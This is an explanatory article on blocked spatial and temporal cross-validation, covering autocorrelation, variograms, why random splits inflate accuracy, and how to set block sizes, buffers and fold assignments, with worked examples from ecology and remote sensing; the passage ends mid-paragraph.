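# Spatial and temporal blocked cross-validation: testing whether a learned model generalises to new regions and periods

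## Dependent data and what a test split should imitate

Blocked cross-validation tests a predictive model on places or periods that its training data do not cover. The modeller divides the data into contiguous regions or stretches of time, trains the model on some of these blocks and measures its error on the rest. Many modellers also discard the observations in a strip around the test block, so that no training observation lies close to it. The method developed in ecology, remote sensing and forecasting, where neighbouring observations tend to be alike and people mostly want predictions for unmeasured places or future years.

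### Cross-validation and its assumption

A model's error on its own training data is nearly always too low, since a flexible model can come close to memorising them, and fresh data cost money. Cross-validation gets round this by reusing one dataset. The modeller splits the n observations into k groups, or folds, trains the model on all but one fold, measures its error on the fold left out, and repeats until every fold has had its turn. The estimate is the average over the folds:

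estimated error = (1/k) × Σᵢ (mean loss on fold i of the model trained without fold i)

The loss might be the squared difference between prediction and observation, or a count of wrong classifications. Most people assign observations at random to five or ten folds. Setting k = n, so that each fold holds a single observation, gives leave-one-out cross-validation.

*mlr3spatiotempcv* (Schratz, Becker and colleagues, 2024), a paper on an R package for splitting spatial and temporal data, describes the k-fold estimate as nearly unbiased when the observations are independent draws. This condition involves two requirements. The test observations must resemble the cases the model will be used on. If surveyors visited only farms near roads, no reshuffling of those farms will reveal the error on remote ones. The test observations must also be independent of the training observations. Otherwise a test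 value may be nearly a copy of a training value, and the model can predict it correctly without having learned anything general.

Standard cross-validation works when observations are independent, but it does not always require independence. *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* gives a criterion for when the procedure still suits correlated observations. Roughly, correlation does no harm if future cases will be as strongly correlated with the training data as the held-out cases are, but it causes problems if they will be less so. Liu and Rue (2022), in *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models*, argue that leave-one-out on dependent data tends to imitate interpolation between known values rather than the prediction the user wants to assess.

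### Autocorrelation and the variogram

Autocorrelation is the tendency of observations close in space or time to be alike. *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton, Mortier and colleagues, 2020) combines more than 190,000 forest inventory plots from five central African countries into about 60,000 one-kilometre pixels, each with an estimate of biomass, here the mass of living trees above ground. The values form patches on the map, so the biomass of one pixel is a decent guide to that of the pixel next door. *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017) gives a temporal example, an antelope population whose size fluctuates over the years but always stays near the previous year's.

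The usual tool for measuring how far the likeness reaches is the variogram. Take all pairs of observations, sort them by the distance h between them, and for each distance compute half the average squared difference:

γ(h) = [1 / 2N(h)] × Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)²

where N(h) is the number of pairs about h apart and zᵢ and zⱼ are the two values in a pair. For a time series, h is a lag in days or years. Plotted against h, the curve typically starts low, because near neighbours differ little, then climbs and flattens out. The height of the plateau is the sill. The range is the distance at which the curve reaches it, and pairs farther apart than the range are no more alike than any other distant pair. Often the curve does not start from zero, because even measurements taken almost side by side differ somewhat; the height of that initial jump is the nugget.

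*ETL 1110-1-175*, a technical letter from the US Army Corps of Engineers, explains that some variograms only approach their sill asymptotically, so their range depends on how close to the sill is considered close enough. Trachsel and Telford (2016), in *Technical note*, warn that for one common family of curves, the R package gstat reports a range parameter equal to about two-sevenths of the distance at which autocorrelation effectively ends. Using that parameter as the range would leave far too small a gap between training and test data.

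The choice of variable for the variogram also matters. In the central African data, biomass (the response, or variable to predict) was correlated up to about 120 km, while the predictors (climate, terrain and satellite reflectance) had ranges of roughly 250 to 500 km. Ploton and colleagues then fitted a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, and ran a random ten-fold cross-validation. The residuals, which are the observed values minus the predictions, showed no spatial structure.

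Residuals that show no autocorrelation do not justify splitting the data at random, although analysts learn to check them because classical regression assumes independent errors. Roberts and colleagues give an example in which rainfall partly drives the antelope population, as do several unmeasured factors that drift slowly from year to year. If rainfall happens to drift with them, the model's estimate of rainfall's effect will include theirs, and the residuals will show less autocorrelation than they should. In their spatial example, a lizard spreads gradually through an archipelago from a single source, so nearby islands have similar populations. Nearby islands also have similar climates. Climate would therefore help a model predict the population even if it had no effect on the lizard, because it roughly indicates where an island is.

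This happens with real data too. In *The secret assumption of transfer functions*, Telford and Birks (2005) tested models that infer sea temperature from the species mix of foraminifera, shelled plankton whose remains accumulate on the sea floor. Under cross-validation in the North Atlantic, neural networks and the modern analogue technique, which looks up the most similar modern samples, beat simpler models of how each species responds to temperature. On samples from the South Atlantic, all of them did about equally well. The analogue technique's residuals had little spatial structure, while those of the simpler models had plenty. Since the technique with the clean residuals lost its advantage in the South Atlantic, it seems safer to treat clean residuals as no evidence either way.

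### Four jobs for a model

Since the harm depends on the use, a modeller has to decide where and when the model will predict before choosing a split. Schratz and colleagues recommend a split that imitates how the model will be used and respects the structure of the data. In their example, a team wants to map crops from satellite images and has 2,000 grid cells from 100 fields, each growing one crop. A random split of the cells would test the model mostly on fields whose crop is already in the training data, where no prediction is needed. To predict crops in other fields of the same region, the team should hold out whole fields. To predict in the next county, it should hold out whole sub-regions.

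Adding time gives four common jobs.

| Job | Example | What to hold out |
|---|---|---|
| Fill gaps inside a sampled region | Crops in unsurveyed fields of a surveyed county | Single observations if the samples lie at random across the region; whole fields, sites or clusters if they do not |
| Predict a new region | Crops in the next county | Contiguous sub-regions, with all their dates |
| Predict later periods at known places | Next year's antelope count in a monitored park | Everything after a cut-off date; earlier records from the same parks stay in training |
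| Predict later periods at new places | Next year's count in a park nobody has monitored | Later records from some parks, after removing from training those parks' earlier records and every park's later ones |

A random split is most defensible when the model will be used for gap-filling. Roberts and colleagues, who generally favour blocking, accept that random cross-validation may be fair when a model will only predict within the same places and times as its training data and will not be used to draw causal conclusions. However, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, point out that field data often come from a few densely sampled areas with wide gaps between them. A location in the middle of such a gap is within the overall extent of the data but may be as far from any training point as a new region would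 be.

When a model will be used in new regions, the held-out area should differ from the training data about as much as those regions do. For example, *AEF-Econ* (2026), a study of socioeconomic prediction from satellite data, trains on 26 cities in the east, centre, south, north and northeast of China and tests on 10 cities in the northwest and southwest. It also runs a random split within cities, but only as an upper bound on performance.

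Forecasting tasks need a split that follows the order of events, which two standard schemes do not guarantee on their own. Leave-time-out, as Schratz and colleagues describe it, puts randomly chosen dates in the test fold, so the training data can include dates both before and after them. This suits filling in a missing month but imitates forecasting poorly. Leave-location-out holds out places but ignores dates, so a model tested on a drought year at a held-out site may already have trained on the same drought elsewhere.

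The last job in the table leaves much of the data unused. Suppose ten parks have ten yearly counts each, and the modeller holds out two parks and the final two years. The test set has 4 counts and the training set has 64 (eight parks, eight years). The other 32 share either a park or a year with the test set, and the modeller has to leave them out of both sets.

### Interpolation, extrapolation and two kinds of shift

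Interpolation means predicting among the training data and extrapolation means predicting beyond them, but "among" and "beyond" can refer to geography, time or predictor values. Suppose the antelope model is trained on data from 2000 to 2020, when annual rainfall ranged from 300 to 700 mm. Estimating a missing count for 2010, when 500 mm fell, is interpolation in both time and rainfall. Predicting the count for 2030 is extrapolation in time, even if 500 mm falls again. Predicting the count for a year with 900 mm is extrapolation in rainfall, whatever the date.

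Geographic distance and environmental difference usually go together, because places far apart tend to differ in climate and terrain, but a distant valley can have weather similar to the study area's, and a mountain just outside the area can have very different weather. Linnenbrink and colleagues argue against a strict division between interpolation and extrapolation. They compare the distances from prediction locations to their nearest training points with the distances among the training points. The mismatch is small when samples lie at random across the map, grows as samples cluster, and is largest when the target is a separate region. Most mapping projects fall between these extremes.

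A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data the model is used on. One of its two kinds is covariate shift, in which the distribution of the predictors, p(x), changes but the way the response depends on them, p(y | x), stays the same. It would be covariate shift if most years in the 2030s had 350 mm of rain but such a year still supported as many antelope as it used to. The training and test cities in *AEF-Econ* differ in climate, terrain and economic development, so its cross-region test involves at least covariate shift.

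Concept shift is a change in p(y | x). For example, if farmers fence off the river, 500 mm of rain might support half as many animals as before, and the rainfall record would not show the change. The plankton data contain a subtler case. Trachsel and Telford caution that test sets from another ocean run into cryptic species, which are distinct but look identical under the microscope. If these species prefer different temperatures, the same shell counts correspond to a different sea temperature. They therefore expect a distant test set to somewhat overstate the error of a model that will only be used in its home ocean.

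A blocked split can reveal concept shift, a change in the relationship between the predictors and the outcome, only if that relationship already varies among the blocks. If the relationship is the same in every region of the dataset but different in a new region, no way of splitting the existing data will reveal the change.

### How blocking became common advice

Researchers held out random parts of their samples before there was a theory of cross-validation. Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, traces the random division of a sample back to an educational study of 1931, and credits Mosteller and Tukey with the first clear general statement of leave-one-out, in 1968. Stone also describes a cautious statistician who sets aside a random part of the sample and then "plays without inhibition on what is left", confident that the hidden part will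 give an unbiased assessment. The same paragraph mentions criminological studies whose construction and validation samples could be several years apart. That split is much closer to a temporal block than to a random one, though Stone did not dwell on the difference.

In 1994 the statisticians Burman, Chow and Nolan proposed h-block cross-validation to handle dependence in time series. It leaves out of the training data the h observations on either side of each test point, as well as the point itself. The ecologists Telford and Birks applied the idea to space in *Evaluation of transfer functions in spatially structured environments* (2009), omitting every sample within h kilometres of the test site. They found that some recently published models for reconstructing climate from fossils had no predictive power.

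The 2017 review by Roberts and colleagues turned these scattered practices into general advice. It quotes Stone's cautious statistician but disagrees, arguing that a random set-aside does not give an unbiased judgement when data have a dependence structure. It recommends blocking wherever such structure exists, even if the residuals look clean and even if the model explicitly accounts for correlation. Ecography's *Structure in your data can undermine your model validations* (2017), a plain summary of the review, adds that in ecology such structure "seems to be everywhere". The review also concedes that few earlier studies had checked whether blocked estimates are closer to the true error or merely larger. It warns that a block can remove a whole range of predictor values from training, which forces the model to extrapolate when it is meant to interpolate.

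## Why random splits overstate generalisation

A random split scatters the test observations among the training observations, so almost every test point has training points close by. If the model will later predict places or dates farther from its data, the test error will usually be too low, for two reasons. First, the values at neighbouring training points are often close to the test value already. Second, a flexible model can use predictors that vary smoothly over space or time as a rough guide to position, and so reproduce a pattern without capturing what causes it. Leaving a gap around the test data fairly reliably fixes the first problem but may not fix the second, because these predictors may still indicate position beyond the gap.

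### Close neighbours

Suppose a modeller wants to predict a quantity at one place and has a single measurement, z₁, from a distance d away. The quantity has the same known mean μ and variance σ² everywhere, and the correlation between two places is ρ = exp(−d/a), where the length a sets how quickly it fades with distance. A linear prediction starts from the mean and adds some fraction c of the neighbour's departure from it:

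prediction = μ + c(z₁ − μ)

The expected squared error of this prediction is σ²(1 − 2cρ + c²). It is smallest when c = ρ, so the best the modeller can do is

error variance = σ²(1 − ρ²) = σ²(1 − exp(−2d/a))

With σ² = 1 and a = 40 km, this gives:

| Distance to the neighbour | Correlation | Error variance | Share of variance predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 0.95 | 0.095 | 90% |
| 20 km | 0.61 | 0.63 | 37% |
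| 60 km | 0.22 | 0.95 | 5% |

Under a random split, the typical test point might be 2 km from its nearest training point, where the model's error variance is 0.095. If people then use the model 60 km from its training data, the error variance is 0.95, ten times as large (about three times in RMSE). The model makes the best linear prediction at both distances, so the discrepancy arises because the test points were much closer to the training data than the places where people use the model.

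Collecting more data in the same area would make the mismatch worse. Doubling the number of samples would reduce the typical distance to about 1.4 km and the reported error variance to 0.068, while the error 60 km away would stay at 0.95. Clustered sampling has a similar effect. *Navigating Challenges in Spatial Machine Learning* (Nowosad, Bonannella and colleagues, 2026) shows that it leaves random folds far too close together.

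The neighbour also stops being useful well inside the autocorrelation range. For a curve that never quite reaches its sill, the range is commonly taken as the distance where the correlation falls to 0.05, which is about 120 km in this example. At about 60 km, the neighbour accounts for only 5% of the variance, because the error depends on the square of the correlation.

These figures rest on generous assumptions, chiefly that the modeller knows the mean and that the measurements contain no noise. If noise made up a fifth of the variance in the observations, the error variances for a new observation would be 0.42 at 2 km and 0.97 at 60 km, and the ratio would drop from ten to a little over two. Extra neighbours raise the ratio. With no noise and one neighbour on each side along a straight line, both at distance d, the error variances are 0.05 and 0.91. Real models also have predictors such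 as rainfall or elevation, and if those correctly explain part of the variance, the formula applies only to the rest.

If the modeller does not know the mean, the simplest method is to copy the neighbour's value. The error variance is then 2σ²(1 − exp(−d/a)), or twice the height of the variogram at distance d. At 2 km this is 0.098, almost as low as for the best linear prediction. At 60 km it is 1.55, considerably higher than the 1 that results from predicting the mean everywhere. A random split would therefore rate copying and the best linear prediction as nearly equal, even though copying performs badly far from the data.

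### Predictors that stand in for position

The second mechanism operates even when the held-out fields have no close neighbours in the training set. Suppose crop yield in a region depends on soil depth, which nobody has measured. The soil is deeper in the wetter east, so rainfall has a correlation of 0.9 with yield even though it has no effect on the crop. With both variables scaled to a variance of 1, a regression of yield on rainfall has an error variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. A random split will reproduce that figure, because the held-out fields lie in the same region and follow the same east–west pattern.

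In a region where rainfall and soil depth are unrelated, the model's predictions still vary with rainfall, so its error variance becomes 1 + 0.9² = 1.81. The best linear prediction from a neighbour can never do this badly, because it moves toward the mean as the neighbour gets farther away, and its error variance levels off at σ². A regression on a stand-in predictor makes no such adjustment. Roberts and colleagues point out more generally that such a model may predict well as long as the link between the stand-in and the true cause holds, and fail completely where it does not.

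Coordinates are the most obvious stand-ins. A decision tree splits data at thresholds, so a few splits on latitude and longitude can box in a cluster of samples, and the tree can then predict the cluster's average everywhere in the box. *Can Moran Eigenvectors Improve Machine Learning of Spatial Data?* (2025) reports from experiments on synthetic data that adding coordinates alone lets machine learning models account for effects that vary over space. This helps with predictions among the samples, but beyond the sampled area the tree extends its outermost boxes regardless of what the land there is like.

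Meyer, Reudenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Importance of spatial predictor variable selection in machine learning applications*, compared random folds with folds that held out whole blocks or clusters when mapping a German research forest near Marburg. Their land-cover data had about 185,000 one-metre pixels, but these came from only 364 hand-drawn polygons, most of them uniform inside. Their leaf-area data had 824 pixels in 11 clusters, each within a circle of 60 m radius. They trained random forests on image, terrain and location variables. With random folds, a held-out pixel in the leaf-area data still had nearly 70 pixels from its own circle in the training set. Latitude and longitude then mostly identify the cluster, and the model can predict the pixel from that cluster's typical leaf area. The models reproduced their training data but failed to predict elsewhere, and the maps contained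 visible artefacts that the team traced to the location variables.

Meyer and colleagues also count elevation and distances to fixed points among the risky variables. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) calls such misleading variables "clever Hans predictors", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture.

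Leaving out the coordinates may not stop a model from using location, because climate, terrain and some features that neural networks extract from images also vary smoothly across space. AlphaEarth, a Google model, condenses a year of satellite data into 64 numbers for each ten-metre patch of ground, without taking coordinates as an explicit input. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings*, tried to recover the coordinates of 284 European solar farms from such numbers. They chose solar farms because these look much alike everywhere, and kept farms within 25 km of each other in the same fold. The average error was about 180 km with AlphaEarth, 392 km with the raw values of a single satellite pixel, and 1,350 km for random guesses within the range of the training farms.

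Random guessing is a weak baseline because Spain has 231 of the 284 farms, so always guessing central Spain would probably do far better. A harder test left out whole countries. Models trained on AlphaEarth features without any British farms still located the 15 British ones with average errors of 157 to 189 km, but errors for the two Romanian farms were at least 884 km. The features therefore seem to contain a fair amount of information about location, at least within western Europe, and a model could use it even without being given coordinates.

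The same thing happens in time. Atmospheric carbon dioxide has risen so steadily for decades that a model can infer the date from it. Carbon dioxide will then appear to explain anything else that has trended in one direction over the same years.

### Why the residuals can look clean

In the crop example, as with the antelope and rainfall, the stand-in absorbs a spatial pattern that would otherwise appear in the residuals. The residuals then contain only the local mismatch between rainfall and soil depth, which may vary from field to field with no spatial pattern. If so, their variogram is as flat as if the modeller had measured soil depth itself.

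Nearby data points can create the same appearance even without a stand-in variable. A model that predicts mainly from points 2 km away gets the broad pattern right wherever it has data, so its errors are mostly noise and very local variation.

Random splits can overstate generalisation even when the model represents the dependence explicitly. Roberts and colleagues fitted a model of habitat use, with a separate baseline for each animal, to satellite-tracked positions of 43 female elk in Alberta. When they spread each elk's positions over all five folds, the model appeared to predict habitat use extremely well. Its scores were clearly lower, and much more variable, when they held out whole animals. Separating the animals' home ranges as well made no further difference, so the inflated scores in this case came from having the same elk in both the training and test data. The separate baselines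 may have given sound estimates of the habitat effects, but they did not stop the random folds from overstating how well the model would predict a new elk.

### How large the inflation is

In a simulation the true error is known, so it is possible to check whether blocked cross-validation estimates that error more accurately than random cross-validation or merely gives a larger number. Roberts and colleagues generated 100 artificial landscapes in which a species' abundance depended on four spatially autocorrelated environmental variables. They trained a random forest on each landscape and treated its average error on the other 99 as the true error. Random folds gave estimates well below the true error. Blocked folds came much closer, particularly after the researchers excluded test sites whose environment was unlike anything in the training data.

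Real data seldom include 99 other landscapes, but a good experimental design can at least rule out some other explanations. *Spatially autocorrelated training and validation samples inflate performance assessment* (Kattenborn, Schiefer and colleagues, 2022) has one of the cleaner designs. The team took drone photographs of 47 sites in the Black Forest, each 100 by 100 m, and cut them into tiles about 2.6 m across. They trained a convolutional neural network, a type of model that detects visual patterns, to label the tree species in every pixel, using 80% of the tiles from some of the sites. They then tested the trained network on the remaining 20% of tiles from those sites and on tiles from seven sites not used in training. Because both tests used the same network, the amount of training data cannot explain the gap between their results.

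The score was F1, which penalises both missed and false detections. The random test overstated it by 14.6% when the network had trained on 40 sites, 17.7% with 25 and 27.9% with 10. Flipping the training images and varying their colours, a common remedy for overfitting, did not reduce the overstatement.

The result is a little surprising, because branching patterns and crown shapes ought to transfer from one wood to the next far better than a loose statistical link between satellite reflectance and biomass. Part of the explanation is that tiles less than 20 m apart may show the same tree. But even distant tiles from one site were more alike than tiles from different sites. The drone flights took place between April and November over three years, at various times of day, so each site has its own light and stage of leaf growth. The exact date and hour do not seem to matter much, as neither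 correlated with the size of the inflation at a site. Kattenborn and colleagues conclude that a test should hold out several complete image acquisitions. In an earlier review by Kattenborn and others, more than 90% of studies that used such networks on remote sensing data had not kept training and test data spatially independent.

Global maps show larger drops. Linnenbrink and colleagues cite Ludwig and colleagues (2023), who re-tested two of them using R², the share of variance predicted. R² fell from 0.46 with random folds to 0.19 with spatial folds for the abundance of nematodes (tiny soil worms), and from 0.62 to 0.30 for specific leaf area (leaf area divided by dry mass). If the variance of the test data is roughly the same for both kinds of fold, RMSE rose by about 22% and 36%. These changes are less dramatic than the drops in R², but still large for maps that other researchers may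 use in their own models.

Clustered sampling explains much of this. The original nematode map draws on 6,759 soil samples for the whole planet. Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, find strong clustering in both datasets. The samples are concentrated in Europe and North America, and within those continents around a few heavily studied areas. A random fold tests the model within these clusters, but most of the map lies outside them. Some of the map is still close to a sample, so the true R² could well lie between the two estimates. Nobody has the random sample of the world's nematodes needed to check this.

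*CityRep* (2026) compares random and spatially blocked splits for 11 models that turn satellite images, street photographs, maps or coordinates alone into numerical descriptions of urban locations. A small neural network uses each description to predict eight quantities, such as population and land-surface temperature, in eight cities. The main test divides each city into a 10 by 10 grid of blocks and holds out a fifth of the blocks. A random split with the same proportions gave better scores for most models and tasks, and it changed the ranking of the models.

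The inflation depended strongly on sampling density, as the one-neighbour formula would predict. It was greatest for densely sampled quantities such as population and temperature, and smaller for economic output. London has 266,183 units of population data but only 2,977 of economic output. It has 295,364 units of temperature data, about a hundred times as many as for economic output, although the temperature data come from a satellite product with 1 km pixels and the economic data from a similarly coarse grid. Many neighbouring temperature units must therefore derive from the same satellite reading, so a random split puts near-copies of the training values into the test set.

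The gain from the random split also depended on the type of model. Space2Vec and CaLLiPer, which are trained on shops and other places of interest and then compute their descriptions from coordinates, gained a lot on dense targets. One would expect this of a smooth function of position when training points surround each test point.

Blocked splits did not remove the advantage of position in every task. *CityRep* includes a baseline that applies a fixed formula to longitude and latitude alone. On fine-particle pollution, it reached an R² of 0.49 under the blocked split, ahead of AlphaEarth at 0.39. Pollution varies so gradually across a city that holding out a block a tenth of the city wide barely interrupts the pattern, especially as the block usually touches training blocks. The score is therefore a reasonable guide to accuracy when filling in a missing district, but not to accuracy in a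 city with no pollution data.

### When a random split is fair

A random split is a fair test of how well a model fills gaps between training points scattered at random across the whole prediction area. *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (2023) says that a random split might also suffice when the points are evenly spread.

If the samples are a random selection of locations, a random tenth of them is too, so the average error on that tenth estimates map accuracy, the average error over every location in the area. The held-out points are also about as far from the remaining samples as a typical location is from the full set. If that distance is 2 km, users of the map will get an error variance of 0.095, and a test at 60 km would be misleading. Ten-fold cross-validation is slightly pessimistic, because removing a tenth of the points lengthens the typical distance by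 about 5%, which raises the reported error variance to 0.100. Simulations on randomly spread samples also favour random folds over blocked ones.

Predictors that stand in for position are mostly harmless under these conditions. If rainfall varies with soil depth throughout the region, and the map covers only that region, the model's yield predictions will be accurate even though it attributes the effect of soil depth to rainfall. It would still be a mistake to conclude from the model that irrigation raises yields.

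Kattenborn and colleagues also distinguish judging a particular map from judging a method that others will apply to new images, and they consider the second to be the aim of most remote sensing work. Even a perfectly random sample of one region does not make a random split a fair test of such a method, because every test point is still inside that region. Random samples are also hard to obtain. A team may well be able to choose its plots at random in a single forest or county, but Meyer and Pebesma doubt that anyone will ever collect a random field sample of the whole globe, and none of the global mapping studies they discuss had one.

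## Cutting spatial blocks and setting the buffer between them

Spatial blocks make a test harder mainly by moving the test points away from the training data, and most choices about how to cut them matter only through their effect on this distance. Block size and buffer width have the largest effect. Without a buffer, a block has to be many times wider than the autocorrelation range, because the points along its edge are right next to training points. Adding a buffer about as wide as the range allows the block to be much smaller. Modellers normally estimate the range first, then choose the shape and size of the blocks, assign them to folds, add the buffer and check the result.

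### Estimating the range

A modeller can compute a variogram for the response, the predictors or the model's residuals, and the three may give very different ranges. Roberts and colleagues treat the residual range as the minimum distance between training and test data, but they recommend looking at the raw data first because residuals can appear uncorrelated even when the data are not independent.

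In *Package 'blockCV'*, the manual for an R package that many ecologists use to cut blocks, Valavi, Elith and colleagues (2026) also prefer residuals and call the other two variograms exploratory proxies. The package can still suggest a block size from the predictors alone. According to an earlier edition of the manual (Valavi, Elith and colleagues, 2023), it samples 5,000 points from each predictor layer, fits a variogram to each layer and returns the median of their ranges. For the central African forests, this would give a block size between 250 and 500 km, although biomass itself was correlated only up to about 120 km.

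The response's autocorrelation range is probably the best single default. Mahoney, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Performance of Spatial Cross-Validation Approaches*, compared several schemes on simulated landscapes where the response was autocorrelated over distances up to about 25% of the map's width. The most accurate settings of each scheme put the centre of the test set 24% to 41% of the map's width from the training data, so the response's range was near the low end of these distances.

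For variograms that only approach their sill, *How Many Independent Samples Does a Satellite Image Contain?* (2026) recommends the practical range, the lag at which the fitted curve reaches 95% of its sill. The range may also depend on direction. In an example from Roberts and colleagues, a model lacks an important temperature variable, so its residuals stay similar over much longer distances from north to south than from east to west. Square blocks or circular buffers based on one average range would be wider than necessary from east to west. Separate variograms for the two directions would show the difference, and rectangular blocks that are longer from north to south would fit it better.

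### Choosing the shape

The simplest way to cut a map is with a regular grid of squares or hexagons. A hexagon's perimeter is about 7% shorter than that of a square with the same area. The drawback of any grid is that its lines don't follow the landscape. Mahoney and colleagues note that one block may span a large range of altitude or reach across a river and combine two separate populations.

Clustering the sample locations avoids some of this. An algorithm such as k-means groups nearby points, and each group becomes a block. The blocks are usually rounder than grid cells, with fewer points along their edges, and their boundaries follow gaps in the sampling. K-means starts from random positions, so repeated runs can give different blocks, and comparing the runs shows how much the error estimate depends on where the boundaries fall.

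Natural units such as river catchments, mountain ranges or sea basins make sense as blocks when the model will predict for a whole new unit of that kind. For example, if a water agency wants predictions for unmonitored catchments, holding out whole catchments tests the model on the same task. The units may vary a lot in size and number of observations, though, and neighbouring catchments share a boundary, so they may need a buffer too.

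The blockCV package takes block sizes in metres. If the coordinates are in degrees, it converts the sizes by default at 111,325 m per degree, which is correct for longitude only at the equator. At 60° north a degree of longitude is half as long, so a modeller who asks for 50 km blocks will get blocks about 25 km wide from east to west. Projecting the map first solves the problem.

### Choosing the size

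Roberts and colleagues tested block size in the simulation of species abundance described earlier. Each of the 100 landscapes was a grid of 50 by 50 cells, and the random forest's residuals were autocorrelated up to about 10 cells. They held out blocks of 10 by 10 cells, 20 by 20 cells and half the grid (25 by 50). They also held out single cells, excluding from training every cell within a radius of 5, 8 or 10 cells of the held-out cell.

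Blocks had to be substantially larger than the 10-cell range to give a good estimate of the true error. For single cells, a buffer about as wide as the range was enough.

The reason is mostly the distance between test and training cells. In a block of 20 by 20 cells surrounded by training cells, even the centre is only about 10 cells from the nearest training cell. Practically every cell in the block is therefore within the 10-cell range of a training cell, even though the block is twice as wide as the range. When the block is half the grid, about 60% of its cells are more than 10 cells from the dividing line.

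A larger example shows the trade-off between size and buffer. Suppose the study region is a square 200 km on a side and the autocorrelation range is 20 km. The modeller holds out an interior block 50 km on a side. Only a central square of 10 by 10 km is more than 20 km from training land, so 96% of the block is within the range. In general, for an interior block of side L and a range R, with L at least 2R, this share is

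share within range = 1 − (1 − 2R/L)²

To bring it below 10%, the block would have to be about 780 km wide, or 39 times the range, which is far larger than the whole region. A 20 km buffer reduces the share to zero at the cost of some training data:

| Test block | Share of block within 20 km of training land, without buffer | Region left for training, without buffer | Region left for training, with 20 km buffer |
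|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km square in the interior | 96% | 94% | 81% |
| 50 km square in a corner | 64% | 94% | 88% |
| 100 km square in a corner | 36% | 75% | 64% |
| Half the region | 20% | 50% | 40% |

The small interior block with a buffer leaves more land for training than the 100 km block without one (81% against 75%), and properly separates the test points from the training data. A larger block may still be better if the model will be used deep inside an unsampled region, where most places are much farther than 20 km from any data.

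Many studies nevertheless set the block size equal to the range and add no buffer. *Comparing statistical learning models in wastewater-based epidemiology* (2026) grouped 152 sewage treatment works into ten folds, using grid cells about as wide as the range of the norovirus concentrations. *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for species distribution modeling* (2025) calls a block size chosen this way optimal. However, no point in a square block as wide as the range is farther than half the range from the edge, so training sites just outside the block can be within the range of any test point inside it. If the sites are sparse, the nearest training site may be well beyond the edge, so the problem could be smaller for 152 treatment works than for a satellite image. A table of the distances between test and training sites would show how close they are.

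*From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a set of guidelines for making maps from satellite data, recommends making blocks substantially larger than the residual range and leaving buffers between them. Some datasets cover too small an area for either, and adding more samples from the same area will not help. Roberts and colleagues point out that if autocorrelation extends over more than half the width of the data, no arrangement of blocks will make the folds independent.

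### Assigning blocks to folds

After cutting the blocks, the modeller has to decide how many to hold out at a time. Making each block its own fold is the simplest option and leaves the most data for training, but it requires fitting one model per block. A region with 400 blocks would need 400 models, so many people combine blocks into five or ten folds.

Blocks are usually assigned to folds at random, which tends to spread each fold over the map. Systematic assignment numbers the blocks in a repeating order, row by row. A checkerboard assignment alternates blocks between two folds. Roberts and colleagues also describe an optimised random assignment, in which the modeller draws many assignments, measures how much the predictors differ between folds in each, and keeps the one with the smallest differences. They advise against putting contiguous blocks in the same fold if the aim is interpolation,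 because the folds may then have very different environments.

Systematic assignment can group blocks in this way by accident. In a four-by-four grid of blocks with four folds, numbering the folds from left to right along each row puts each column in its own fold. Mahoney and colleagues found that estimated error jumped markedly in such cases. With random assignment, it rose more gradually as the number of folds fell, probably because neighbouring blocks ended up in the same fold more often.

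The number of test blocks per fold matters more with a buffer, because the buffer has to surround every test block. In the 200 km region, a checkerboard of 50 km blocks without a buffer leaves half the land for training. A 20 km buffer cuts this to 8% of the land, because each training block has test blocks on two, three or four sides. A model trained on so little data will probably have a larger error than the final model, regardless of how distance affects the error. With a buffer, it is usually better to hold out one block at a time, or a few blocks that are close together.

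The satellite mapping guidelines report that most studies in their field use a single split, assigning each block once to training, validation or test. This takes little computation, but the result may depend heavily on which blocks are in the test set. If a region has 16 blocks and three are in the test set, one unusual mountain block could change the score considerably. Rotating every block through the test set removes this dependence.

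### Buffered leave-one-out

Buffered leave-one-out replaces the block with a single observation. It works as follows:

1. Choose a buffer radius h, usually the autocorrelation range.
2. Take one observation i as the test point.
3. Remove from training that observation and every other observation within h of it.
4. Train the model on the rest and predict observation i.
5. Repeat for all n observations, then combine the errors.

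The resulting estimate is

RMSE(h) = √[(1/n) × Σᵢ (zᵢ − ẑᵢ,ₕ)²]

where zᵢ is the observed value and ẑᵢ,ₕ is the prediction from the model trained without any data within h of i. With h = 0 this is ordinary leave-one-out, at least if no two observations share a location.

The method has no block edges, so no test point has a training point closer than h. It also leaves most of the data for training. In the 200 km region, a circle with a radius of 20 km covers only 3% of the land. Roberts and colleagues suggest the method for clustered samples, where a regular grid would produce some nearly empty blocks and some very full ones.

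Leaving out one observation at a time takes more computing time, because each observation needs its own model. One of the simulated landscapes requires 2,500 random forests, compared with four or sixteen for typical blocks. For the 60,000 pixels of the African biomass data, training would take about 42 days on one machine if each model took a minute. To reduce this time, the modeller could test on only a random sample of points. With 500 test points, the job would take a little over eight hours, and the modeller could still train each model on all the data outside the buffer.

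Buffers work poorly with ordinary random folds. *Package 'spatialsample'* (Mahoney and Silge, 2024) documents a function that puts a buffer around every test point and makes ten folds by default. Suppose the 200 km region contains 2,500 evenly scattered observations. Each random fold then has 250 test points, and their 20 km buffers together cover more than 99% of the region, so almost no training data remain. The user has to request one observation per fold to get buffered leave-one-out.

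Leave-one-disc-out is a compromise between leaving out single points and leaving out blocks. For each observation, the test set is that observation and all its neighbours within a chosen radius, with a buffer around the disc. The discs overlap, so points in densely sampled areas appear in more test sets and have more influence on the average.

### Which scheme comes closest

Mahoney and colleagues extended the simulation of Roberts and colleagues to compare random folds, grid blocks, clusters, buffered leave-one-out and leave-one-disc-out under many settings. They again used 100 landscapes of 50 by 50 cells and a random forest. Four of the forest's seven predictors had no influence on the response, which gave it plenty of opportunity to learn misleading patterns. They took the forests' RMSE on the other landscapes, which averaged 0.715, as the true error. They then counted how often each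 scheme's estimate fell between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the true values.

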